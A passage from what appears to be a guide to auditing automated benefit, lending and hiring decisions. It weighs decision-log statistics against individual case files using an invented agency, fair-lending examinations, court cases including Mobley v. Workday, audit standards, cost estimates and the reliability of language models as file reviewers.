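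Next, the auditors open the denied claimant's file. In the previous section, they judged that an officer's note citing the record was 30 times as likely if the record caused the denial as if it did not. Finding such a note would raise the probability that the record caused the denial from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 99% (120 to 1). Not finding one would lower it to 74%.

This example assumes that outdated records are equally common among all types of claimant. If they are not, the log can be very misleading. Applied to the agency, two of the possible worlds in the supplement's table would produce similar logs. In one, an outdated record raises the chance of denial by 80 percentage points, and the log would show denial rates of 90% with an outdated record and 10% without. In the other, outdated records have no effect on average, but 90% of the claimants who would have been denied anyway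 had one, compared with 10% of those who would never have been denied. The log would then show denial rates of 82% and 18%.

Case files can help auditors tell such worlds apart, for instance by showing how many claimants with outdated records had too much income from other sources. The method's main attraction is that case evidence can change how much auditors trust the statistical comparison, as well as what they believe about one claimant. In a later chapter, also called *Mixing methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs treat both kinds of evidence as observations of different parts of one causal model.

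The drawback is that the answer depends on the auditors' starting beliefs. An auditor who gave the payroll explanation a 50% chance before finding the note would end at 97%, while one who gave it 1% would end at only 23%, even though both calculated correctly. An agency under investigation could reasonably object to a finding that depended on such a choice, so auditors should write down their assumptions before they open the files and publish the results under several sets of assumptions. They should also keep this analysis separate from the 14.4%, which doesn't depend on beliefs about causes.

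### A mortgage examination in which the files overruled the statistics

The log and the case evidence sometimes appear to conflict. *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2000) describes a Federal Reserve examination of a large mortgage lender in which a regression suggested discrimination, but the file review led examiners to reject that conclusion.

The examiners first used public mortgage data to match each minority application with white applications for the same type of loan, in the same market and quarter, with similar incomes and loan amounts. In one metropolitan area, the lender had refused 17.3% of matched minority applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans and 8.4% of matched white applicants. The examiners chose 420 of these applications for closer study. They dropped 10 because of coding errors or missing files and 70 because the loans belonged to a special programme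 with different rules, which left 340. The lender had refused 43 of these, including 30 of the 154 from minority applicants and 13 of the 186 from white applicants.

The examiners collected 72 items of data from each file, including income, debts, credit history and the value of the property. Economists then fitted a regression based on the lender's stated policy. After they accounted for these factors, minority applicants were still less likely to get a loan, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0185). For an applicant with average income and none of the other features in the model, being from a minority raised the chance of refusal from 2.6% to 7.3%. For a similar applicant borrowing more than 80% of the property's value, it rose from about 7% to 19%.

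The examiners then read all 43 refused files. In 20 of them, the main reason for refusal was an incomplete application or information the lender couldn't verify, such as income or savings. Brokers had submitted 12 of these 20. Most of the other refusals also involved something the regression had omitted. Several applicants had unpaid debts with collection agencies, and the examiners had not recorded whether such debts were still open. Others wanted to buy a flat in a building with many vacancies, or relied on rental income while carrying very high debts. The examiners found no comparable applicants whom the lender had treated differently, and concluded that there was no evidence of illegal discrimination.

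The files don't justify the examiners' conclusion, although the file review found real gaps in the regression and the result rested on only 43 refusals. Examiners had also picked this loan category after a first screening of several categories found a statistically significant disparity in it, so the chance of a false positive was probably higher than the p-value suggests.

Incomplete paperwork explains why the lender refused 20 people, but not why 14 of them were minority applicants. Based on the cases in Calem and Longhofer's list of refusals, the lender turned down 9.1% of minority applicants mainly for paperwork, compared with 3.2% of white applicants. At the white rate, it would have refused about five minority applicants for paperwork instead of 14. When Calem and Longhofer ran the regression with paperwork refusals as the only refusals, the minority effect was still significant (p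 = 0.018). It was also significant when they left those refusals out and included only applications made directly to the lender (p = 0.047), though that result is much weaker and depends on just 21 refusals.

Unequal help with paperwork could be the discrimination. Calem and Longhofer acknowledge that the same disparity would appear if staff tried less hard to verify minority applicants' income and assets. They report that examiners found no sign that the lender had spent different amounts of time on the minority and white files it refused for this reason. But that comparison leaves out the applicants whom staff helped successfully, because their loans were approved.

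Suppose 40 white and 40 minority applicants had each left out a document, and staff obtained it from 34 of the white applicants but only 26 of the minority ones. The lender would then refuse 6 white and 14 minority applicants, as it did. Suppose instead that 15 white and 35 minority applicants had left out a document, and staff obtained it from 60% of each group. The lender would again refuse 6 and 14. The 20 refused files could look the same in both situations, so examiners would have to read the approved files to determine which one occurred.

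Even the files might not settle the question, because the lender wrote them. A loan officer who phones an applicant to ask for a payslip may leave no note of the call, so a file without a note doesn't show whether the applicant was called. The examiners could have asked applicants what the lender had requested and when. Brokers had submitted 10 of the 14 minority applications that failed mainly on paperwork, so any unequal treatment may have happened before the lender saw the file.

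The open debts needed a similar check. Five of the six refused applicants whose files mentioned open debts were from minorities. The regression already had a variable for any bankruptcy, collection, court judgment or foreclosure, and about 83 of the 340 applicants had at least one of these. By rereading those 83 files, the economists could have counted how many approved applicants also had open debts, then added open debts as a variable and rerun the regression.

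Calem and Longhofer write that "informed examiner judgment must be the final arbiter" of statistical results. Judgment is necessary, but here the examiners used it in place of a test they could have done. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the lender had a recorded reason for most refusals and that nobody had established whether it applied those reasons equally.

### The Apple Card investigation, which began with complaints

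New York's investigation of the Apple Card started instead with individual cases. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he and his wife had had a similar experience. Within days, the bank reviewed both women's applications and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

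For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. It also ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. The department found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

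The department then asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to it. In every case the bank identified factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments, and the decisions appeared consistent with its policy. Many complainants had assumed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms, but the spouses' credit records often differed, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage or held several cards.

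This conclusion is better supported than the one in the mortgage examination. Hundreds of thousands of applications can reveal small differences between groups, and the explanations of individual cases agreed with the regression rather than explaining away its result. The complaints were also a poor guide to how women in general had fared. Most complainants had good access to credit and were surprised by a refusal or a low limit, so they were far from typical of people who struggle to borrow.

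The investigation still leaves room for doubt. The department's account of the regression gives no coefficients or margins of error, so an outsider can't tell how large a difference it might have missed. The bank supplied the explanations for its own decisions. Comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics treats those characteristics as a legitimate basis for lending, although the department acknowledges in its report that credit scores can reflect past discrimination. The bank's quick reversal for the two women does not prove bias, but an auditor would want to know how many other women would have received a higher limit if someone had reviewed their applications too.

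The statistics did not support the charge of discrimination, but the complaints revealed two faults that a regression on approvals and credit limits would not have shown. The bank could not explain its decisions to customers, and it made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. It dropped the wait after the complaints.

### What to do when the log and the cases disagree

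Auditors should first check that they are using the log and the cases to answer the same question. In the mortgage examination, the regression measured whether the lender refused minority applicants more often, and the file review checked whether each refusal had a reason. A lender that enforces its rules more strictly against one group can refuse that group more often and still have a reason for each refusal. Mismatched dates or definitions can also make the results appear to conflict, for example if the log covers first decisions and the case reports include appeals.

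When auditors reading the files find a possible innocent explanation for a gap, they should collect the relevant fact for approved and refused people in both groups and add it to the regression. If the gap disappears, they still have to check whether the factor is legitimate and whether the organisation applied it equally. If the gap remains, the factor explains at most part of it.

The example agency has the opposite problem if the gap between groups disappears in its regression only because the log counts burial money and money held for relatives as income. The auditors should correct the income in the random sample of files and then compare how often the two groups were affected. Until then, they should treat the original regression as unreliable. They should not average the two results or assume that the most recent evidence is right.

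Agreement between the log and the cases needs checking too. If the auditors had found no wrong denials in a simple random sample of 400, there could still be up to about 150 among the 20,000 (at 95% confidence). If the log and the reviewers rely on the same bad rule, they will agree even if it harms many people.

| Log | Cases | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Problem | One fault caused both; or wrong denials affect both groups equally and something else caused the gap | Correct the errors in the sampled cases and see whether the gap closes |
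| Problem | No problem | The log lacks a legitimate factor; the files omit unequal help; or the auditors read too few cases | Record the missing factor for approved and refused people in both groups, rerun the regression, and ask applicants what happened |
| No problem | Problem | The log contains false inputs; the fault is rare or affects all groups; or the cases are unusual | Search the log for similar cases and re-decide a random sample |
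| No problem | No problem | The system works well; the sample missed a rare fault; the log and reviewers share a bad rule; or the people harmed never applied | Calculate how many errors the sample could have missed, compare the rule with the law, and look for people outside the log |

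## How strong the evidence must be for each conclusion

The auditors of the invented benefits agency estimate that it wrongly denied benefits to about 2,880 people in a year, or 14.4% of those it refused. They have also corroborated 55 claimants' reports and know that the system refused group B more often than group A. This is plenty of evidence for some conclusions but far too little for others.

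| Conclusion or action | Evidence it needs | What the example agency's auditors have |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | One corroborated report, or a gap in the log that nobody has explained | Enough |
| Repay one person | A file showing that this person was probably entitled | Enough for the 96 wrong denials in the sample; the 55 corroborated reports still need re-decision |
| State an error rate | A random sample of re-decided cases, with a confidence interval | 14.4%, with an interval of 11.1% to 17.7% |
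| Attribute errors to the system | Reruns with corrected inputs, and similar cases that the suspected fault did not touch | Enough only for the cases they have rerun |
| Find disparate impact | A gap between groups, the rule that causes it, and no sufficient justification for the rule | A gap and a suspected rule |
| Find disparate treatment | Similar people treated differently because of a protected characteristic | Nothing yet |
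| Suspend the system | Reason to think that continuing would do more harm than stopping | An estimate of the harm, but no error rate for the staff who would take over |

The rows aren't strictly in order of difficulty. One woman's file is enough to justify repaying her, while stating an error rate took 400 files, and auditors can't tell from those 400 whether a particular person outside the sample was entitled.

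The error rate helps the agency decide what to do about everyone else. Reviewers found 40% of the marked denials wrong, so if the agency paid all 4,000 people, about 2,400 payments would go to people it had refused correctly. It should reopen all 4,000 claims instead. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, eventually reversed 85% of the fraud findings its computer had made alone, so withdrawing all of them at once would have been right far more often than wrong, and much quicker.

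A decision about suspension can't wait for certainty, because at 2,880 wrong denials a year, each month of delay adds about 240, or 185 if the true number is at the bottom of the confidence interval. The auditors would gain little by narrowing that interval. They need to know how often staff wrongly refuse people when deciding by hand, which they can estimate by re-deciding a sample of the agency's manual decisions. If staff also got 14% of refusals wrong, suspension would achieve nothing except a backlog.

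### What auditors' own standards require

US government auditors follow *Government Auditing Standards*, a Government Accountability Office manual commonly called the Yellow Book. It requires "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for every finding. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant, valid and reliable. More evidence doesn't make up for poor quality, so auditors still need to check reports even if they have 500 of them.

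The Yellow Book gives tests for the reliability of both documents and testimony. Original documents are generally more reliable than copies, and what auditors observe or calculate themselves is generally more reliable than what they learn indirectly. Records are more reliable when the organisation keeping them has good internal controls. Testimony is stronger when the witness can speak freely, has direct knowledge and has no stake in the result. A claimant usually has a stake, and an officer whose manager sits in on the interview can't speak freely, though both usually have direct knowledge. By these tests, a claimant's original payslip is better evidence than the agency's log if the auditors have found many out-of-date inputs in the log.

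A full finding under the Yellow Book has up to four parts: the criteria (what should have happened), the condition (what did happen), the cause and the effect. The example agency's 14.4% is a condition. The auditors need evidence of cause before they can report it as a finding about the software. Many disputes over audits arise because auditors establish the condition and then write as if they had also established the cause.

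Private auditors outside the United States often work to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. It has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and they state the conclusion positively, for example that the agency's published error rate is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept a higher risk, and report only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

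A reader can easily mistake a limited assurance statement for a finding that nothing is wrong. Suppose auditors doing a very light review read ten random refusals at an agency that gets 14.4% of them wrong. About one time in five, they would find no wrong refusals. ISAE 3000 partly protects against this by requiring that limited assurance be meaningful to the reader and that auditors investigate further when they notice a possible misstatement. But a deployer that advertises an "independently assured" system should still say which level of assurance it paid for.

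### How US courts combine statistics with personal accounts

American courts were weighing statistics together with individual accounts long before decisions were automated. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. These workers made up about 9% of the company's 6,472 employees, but only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court said that the witnesses "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life" and upheld the finding that discrimination was the company's regular practice.

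Under *Teamsters*, once the government proves a pattern of discrimination, the court presumes that the employer discriminated against each member of the group who applied, and the employer must show that it had a lawful reason for rejecting that person. People who never applied can also make claims, but they must prove that they would have applied if not for the discrimination.

Later that year, *Hazelwood School District v. United States* dealt with how large a gap must be. The Court took its guide from a case about grand juries, which treated chance as a doubtful explanation when the actual number differs from the expected number by more than two or three standard deviations. Hazelwood, a suburban district near St Louis, had hired 15 Black teachers out of 405 over two years. Across the whole area, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the expected number was about 62 and the shortfall was more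 than six standard deviations. Without the city of St Louis, which was trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black, the figure was 5.7%, so the expected number was about 23 and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The choice of population therefore mattered far more than whether the threshold was two or three, and the Court sent the case back for a decision on which population was right.

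The guide also works poorly for large decision logs. With the example agency's 100,000 claims, a gap of half a percentage point between the groups would exceed two standard deviations, and the actual gap is about 29 standard deviations. For the re-decided files, the guide can be too vague to give a clear answer. Suppose a simple random sample of 400 denials showed that 10% of group A's were wrong and 19% of group B's. The difference would be about 2.6 standard deviations, which is above a threshold of two but below a threshold of three. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one audit in a hundred, and it is more useful for auditors to report that probability than a pass or a fail.

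Defendants cite *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) against small collections of stories. Three women wanted to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees over pay and promotion. They had statistics, a sociologist's testimony and about 120 personal accounts. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the women's claims did not have enough in common for one class action. It noted that *Teamsters* had about one witness for every eight members of the class, while the accounts against Wal-Mart came to one for every 12,500 and covered only 235 of its 3,400 stores. The majority wrote that a few anecdotes selected from millions of decisions "prove nothing at all" about a general policy.

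The majority was right about these accounts but gave a misleading reason. As with the agency's denials, the size of the whole group hardly matters if the accounts are chosen at random. A random sample of 120 of the 1.5 million women would have given the share with any particular experience to within about 9 percentage points. The 120 accounts were weak evidence because lawyers had collected them from women willing to testify, and more than half came from six states. An audit of 400 randomly chosen files from 20,000 denials doesn't have that weakness, and the auditors should say so in case a lawyer objects that they read only one denial in 50.

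### Whether personal accounts need checking

Courts have disagreed, mostly in public contracting cases, about whether someone must verify a witness's account before relying on it. Under *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), a city that wants to favour minority-owned firms needs strong evidence of discrimination. Cities usually offer a statistical study and accounts from business owners.

Three federal appeals courts have said that anecdotal evidence can count even if nobody has verified it. In *Concrete Works v. Denver* (2003), a contractor objected that the accounts in Denver's evidence were unverified. The Tenth Circuit rejected the objection. It described anecdotal evidence as "nothing more than a witness' narrative of an incident", told from the witness's point of view, and said the contractor could have called its own witnesses. The Fourth Circuit took the same view in *H.B.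 Rowe v. Tippett* (2010), and the Ninth Circuit followed both in 2013.

A federal judge in Ohio had reached the opposite conclusion in 1996, reasoning in a case against the city of Columbus that a court can't tell an accurate account from a sincere misreading of events without corroboration. An appeals court later vacated his ruling on other grounds. Even courts that accept unverified accounts rarely treat them as sufficient on their own. In *Coral Construction v. King County* (1991), the Ninth Circuit had at least 57 statements from minority and female contractors but no adequate statistics, and it held that such statements alone can rarely, if ever, show a systemic pattern.

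For an audit, the Ohio judge has the better argument. The Tenth Circuit could tolerate unverified accounts because the other side had a lawyer, a right to cross-examine and a chance to call witnesses. Nobody cross-examines a case report in an audit, so the auditors have to check it themselves. The Tenth Circuit has a point about perceptions, though. Documents can confirm that an officer refused a claimant and ignored her payslip, but they will seldom confirm her belief that the officer did so because of her race. Auditors who corroborate the officer's actions should not present the motive as corroborated too.

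### Why individual files now matter more in US credit examinations

The OCC and the FDIC no longer examine lenders for disparate impact, so their examiners need different evidence. Under the OCC's July 2025 bulletin, examiners will not request or follow up on a bank's own analysis of its disparate-impact risk. The FDIC told banks in August that it would evaluate discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment", as quoted in regreport.info's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’*.

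The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in a rule published in the Federal Register on 22 April (volume 91, page 21,620) and effective 21 July 2026. The bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit claims based on effects alone. It adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a neutral lending criterion now violates the regulation only if it is a proxy that a lender designed or applied to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group.

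The change may not last, because on 27 May the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., arguing that the bureau had exceeded its powers, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The suit did not stop the rule taking effect. Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and Cooley warns lenders that state laws may still impose liability. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used state law to reach a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included the disparate impact of its automated underwriting on Black and Hispanic applicants.

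Federal bank examiners now rely more on individual files to establish discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with similar incomes. Examiners could once ask which rule caused the gap and whether the bank had a good enough reason for it. Now, if an OCC or FDIC examiner traces the gap to a neutral rule, that ends the matter unless someone chose the rule in order to exclude people. If no neutral rule explains the gap, the examiner has to compare files to find applicants whom the bank treated differently despite similar qualifications. Examiners can still use statistics to decide where to look, and the OCC continues to analyse mortgage data for signs of disparate treatment.

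Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) describes the remaining evidence more narrowly, as emails and other documents showing intentional bias. That probably understates what examiners can use, since the procedures still let them infer different treatment by comparing applicants. But if an automated lender treats identical applicants identically, the design records become the best place to look. They might show who proposed a variable, which alternatives the team rejected, and whether anyone knew how closely it tracked race. The change also makes a careless file review more serious. In the mortgage examination described earlier, examiners accepted a reason for each refusal without establishing whether the lender applied those reasons equally, and an examiner who does that today has no second theory to rely on.

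### What the court has accepted in the Workday case

Hiring law still recognises disparate impact, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing how it applies to software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed.

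A hundred rejections are weak evidence of biased software on their own. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, fewer than one in 1,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. For an applicant with a 2% chance each time, the probability of 100 straight rejections is 13%. Many job seekers must have chances that low, whether or not the software is biased.

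In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. She relied on the complaint, Workday's own statements on its website and in written answers, and declarations from four other applicants who described almost uninterrupted rejection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". This limited evidence was enough because the only consequence of provisional approval is that the court sends notices to people who may want to join. Workday wanted the standard to rise as the parties exchanged more evidence. Lin refused, partly because a rising standard would let companies hold back important documents until they had won.

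The order also shows why *Dukes* may be less of an obstacle when software makes the recommendations. Wal-Mart left pay and promotion largely to local managers, so each woman's case could depend on a different person's judgment. Lin quoted a passage from the same opinion, under which applicants who all took the same biased test would have enough in common. If Workday's system is such a test, the plaintiffs can use statistics to prove its overall effect, even if some employers show no effect. They still have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

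Getting the data for that has been hard. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A clause in Workday's contracts let it produce that data under a court order, but she held that this did not amount to control over it. A year earlier, Lin had thought the same clause would probably give Workday access to the data to send notices. Meanwhile, some employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday.

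The plaintiffs have done better on questions of law. Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute covers job applicants, according to HR Dive, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on that question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the case as a class action.

Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the class and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those people. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that 112 employers had switched on a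 disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs' declarations report the same rejections and unanswered applications from both groups.

These are one side's arguments, and the last is weaker than it looks. The declarations come from people who are suing, and almost everyone looking for work gets rejections and unanswered applications. Employers that left the features off are still a sensible comparison group, but a useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. This requires the employers' logs and some indication of age, such as graduation year. The logs could also show which of the 15,000 people the software scored. Workday confirmed in 2025 that, with a customer's consent, it can look up the score its skills-matching feature gave an applicant.

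Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far she has accepted that the allegations deserve a hearing, and nobody has proved in court that the software disadvantages anyone.

### What the court accepted in South Africa

In January 2025, ruling on a challenge to South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, the High Court invalidated several of the grant's regulations, including those authorising automated bank and database checks, according to Wits University. Damons reports that the court ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that the judge also found the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people.

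The court had the regulations, the 79 statements, a disputed estimate, official totals showing that approvals had fallen by about half, and the government's concession that people could not submit new evidence on appeal. It did not have an audited error rate. But a rule that treats any deposit as income is wrong for everyone who holds money for a relative, and a court can strike down such a rule without knowing how many people it has harmed.

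The missing number matters more for the remedy. At the appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the National Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). If the 2021 estimate of 4.5 million wrongly rejected people still held, paying each of them R370 a month would cost about R20 billion a year. Most of the Treasury's figure would then have to come from making the grant more generous or from new applicants. A random sample of refusals would let the judges separate the cost of correcting mistakes from the cost of a larger grant.

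The sample would not reach people who never applied. The appeal judges were also concerned about them. Damons reports that one asked whether the state should insist that people too poor to own a phone apply online. The court reserved judgment, and the government has put its plan for permanent income support on hold until the court rules. Meanwhile, about 8 million people still receive the existing grant, which now runs until March 2028.

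### The objection that vivid cases mislead

Critics of case evidence object that it persuades people far more than its value as proof justifies, and experiments offer good support for this objection. Someone who reads about Buhle Sibya losing a grant over burial money will remember her much longer than they remember a confidence interval.

In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett had people read a detailed portrait of a woman who had been on welfare for many years. They told some readers that her long stay was typical and others that it was very unusual. Both groups judged welfare recipients in general more harshly than people who had not read the portrait. In a second experiment, people watched a filmed interview with either a humane or a brutal prison guard, and they generalised to other guards even after learning that this one was not typical.

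Freling and colleagues' review of 61 papers, *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), found that statistics were more persuasive than anecdotes overall. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, for instance when the threat was severe or concerned their own health. Losing an income or a place on parole is closer to these emotional cases, so anecdotes may persuade an audit's readers more than statistics do.

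The usual reply is to choose the cases at random and print the denominator, the total they came from. The denominator is easy to give, for example "one of an estimated 2,880 wrong denials among 20,000 refusals". But the welfare experiment suggests that it may not be enough, since readers in that experiment generalised even when the researchers had told them not to. Random selection does more because it changes which cases readers see. If the example agency's auditors choose their illustrations at random, the case a reader remembers is more likely to be an ordinary one.

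Auditors must use the sampling weights when they draw cases at random. Of the 96 wrong denials in the sample, 80 came from the marked files, so an unweighted draw would pick a marked case 83% of the time, although marked cases make up only about 56% of the estimated total of wrong denials. Auditors should also include denials that the reviewers upheld. If they summarise ten denials drawn at random from all 20,000, they can expect one or two to be wrong. An agency can also mislead with a vivid case, for example by publicising one claimant who hid a second job, and choosing cases at random guards against that too.

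Auditors should sometimes describe the worst case they found, because even a rare error can ruin someone. They should then say that they picked it for its severity and give their best estimate of how many similar cases there are, even if that estimate is as wide as "between one and a few hundred".

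## What the audit costs and who can run it

Most of the cost of an audit like the example agency's comes from paying people to read case files. The United States has usable estimates of that cost because states already re-examine tens of thousands of benefit decisions a year, and the federal departments that require these reviews publish how long they take.

### Hours per case

The quickest of these reviews covers denials of food aid under SNAP and other decisions against a household. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published in June, allows 3.15 hours per case, about half of it for reading the record. States selected 38,303 such cases in fiscal year 2024. Checking a household that receives food aid takes longer. The staff hours in USDA's May notice of the same title add up to 8.4 per case, including 3.5 for a field investigation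 and half an hour for an interview.

In the unemployment reviews described earlier, investigators contact claimants and employers even when checking a denial. The Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program* (2024) estimates that it takes 6.72 hours to check a denied claim and 10.2 to check a paid one. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026) gives only the 10.2-hour figure, so an auditor planning this much fact-finding should allow for more than 6.72 hours.

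The 2024 document values investigators' time at $58.13 an hour, so checking a denied claim costs about $390. An average state reviews 907 paid and denied claims a year, which costs about $443,000 in staff time. Claimants and employers also spend time answering questions. The department values their time at $9.5 million a year nationally, compared with $23 million for the investigators' time. It doesn't pay claimants or employers for that time, so an audit budget will leave it out unless someone decides to include it.

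The Department of Labor finds that reviews are more accurate and efficient when they happen soon after the decision, partly because staff still remember it. States have to finish 60% of their denied-claim reviews within 60 days and 85% within 90. An agency that reviewed eight denials a week would review about 400 a year, and would rarely have to reconstruct files from years earlier, which Michigan had to do.

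### A budget for 400 re-decisions

The example agency's reviewers decide from the file, so the 3.15-hour figure fits them best. Reading 400 files once would take 1,260 hours. The audit takes much longer because two reviewers decide every case, a third settles the 24 disputes, and the auditors mix in 100 approved claims. The 6.72 hours for an unemployment denial is the closest figure for checking claimants' reports, because both involve interviews and calls to employers. The table marks the hours that are assumptions.

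| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and testing the log | Assumed | 300 |
| Retrieving files and hiding the original results | 800 files × 0.5 (assumed) | 400 |
| Deciding 400 denials twice | 400 × 2 × 3.15 | 2,520 |
| Settling disputed denials | 24 × 3.15 | 76 |
| Deciding the approved claims mixed in | 100 × 2 × 3.15 | 630 |
| Checking 100 claimants' reports | 100 × 6.72 | 672 |
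| Legal and privacy work | Assumed | 200 |
| Agency staff answering questions | Assumed | 300 |
| Managing the audit | One person for a year (assumed) | 1,756 |
| Total | | 6,854 |

The 800 files include 300 for testing the log. At the American rate of $58.13 an hour, the total is about $398,000, excluding office costs and any private firm's profit.

The closest thing to a market price for this kind of work is the price of a disparity study, in which a public body combines contract statistics with business owners' accounts to look for discrimination. State transport departments had paid between about $405,000 and $1.5 million for one, according to a National Academies guide. The guide uses highway budgets from 2007, so prices have probably risen since. Every department interviewed for the guide stressed that the study needs a nearly full-time manager, so the budget above includes one.

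The guide estimates that complete data on subcontracts would cut the cost of a study by 15% to 20%. One department tried to save money by filling the gaps in the data itself, and afterwards strongly urged others to leave the job to the consultant. Similarly, a deployer that keeps a proper log and complete files makes every later audit cheaper.

Halving the margin of error, from 3.3 points to about 1.7, would take 1,600 re-decisions. If the other tasks took no longer, the audit would need about 17,300 hours and cost about $1 million. The extra $606,000 would narrow the estimated range for the error rate from 11–18% to about 13–16%, and it's hard to think of a decision about the agency that this would change.

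The money would be better spent on having one reviewer read each of the 4,000 marked denials, which would cost about $732,000. If 40% were wrong, as in the sample, reviewers would find about 1,600 people whom the agency owed money, with roughly eight hours of work for each. Reading the 16,000 unmarked denials in the same way would take about 39 hours for each wrong denial found.

### What it costs to leave the errors alone

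The audit costs about $138 for each of the estimated 2,880 people wrongly denied, or $180 if the true number is near the bottom of the confidence interval. If the benefit were worth $300 a month, each of these people would lose more than either amount within three weeks. Debts, missed rent and worse health would add to that loss.

That comparison makes the audit look slightly better than it is, because the audit doesn't itself pay anyone. It identifies the 96 people in the sample and some of those who sent in reports, but the rest gain only if the agency acts on the findings. Adding the cost of reopening the marked denials brings the total to about $1.13 million, or $707 for each of the 1,600 people that reopening them should find. Even so, a claimant denied $300 a month would lose more than $707 in less than two and a half months.

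For the agency, however, paying 2,880 more people $300 a month would cost $864,000 a month. An agency that pays for a thorough audit will then also have to pay the additional people the audit identifies, so even honest managers may prefer a narrower one.

### Letting language models read the files

Reading all 20,000 denials once would take a person 63,000 hours, or about 36 working years. A language model could do it far more cheaply, and researchers already use models on collections of this size. For *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, Rehaag (2026) used AI tools with human checks to extract facts from nearly 29,000 published Canadian refugee decisions. About one claim in nine came more than a year after the person first entered Canada. Refusals of these late claims were more likely to be overturned on review if the case involved persecution over gender or sexual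 orientation.

Rehaag's tools mostly had to find facts stated in the decisions, such as when someone arrived and what they feared. An auditor can similarly use a model to pull dates and incomes out of case files or sort 500 claimants' reports by subject. Re-deciding a case is harder because the model has to judge whether a deposit was income, and the file may not contain a direct answer.

Recent studies that compared models with people on tasks needing judgment found only moderate agreement. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) had models classify statements in the instruction files that programmers write for AI coding tools. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and human coders. In a separate check of 60 statements, a human reader who had not seen the models' answers agreed with them on a statement's subject only 32% to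 37% of the time. Some of that disagreement may be due to human error, but two models can still agree because they share a misreading, so a second model is a poor substitute for a second human reviewer.

*AppellateGen* (2026) tested a task closer to re-decision. Four legal experts independently reviewed 50 appeal cases that a model had also assessed, and kappa on the categorical judgment was 0.452. The paper calls this substantial agreement, though a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is usually labeled "moderate". At the example agency, where reviewers found 24% of the sampled denials wrong, a kappa of 0.45 would mean the model disagreed with them on about 80 of 400 files. If those disagreements were split evenly, the model would miss about 40 of the 96 wrong denials and flag about 40 correct ones.

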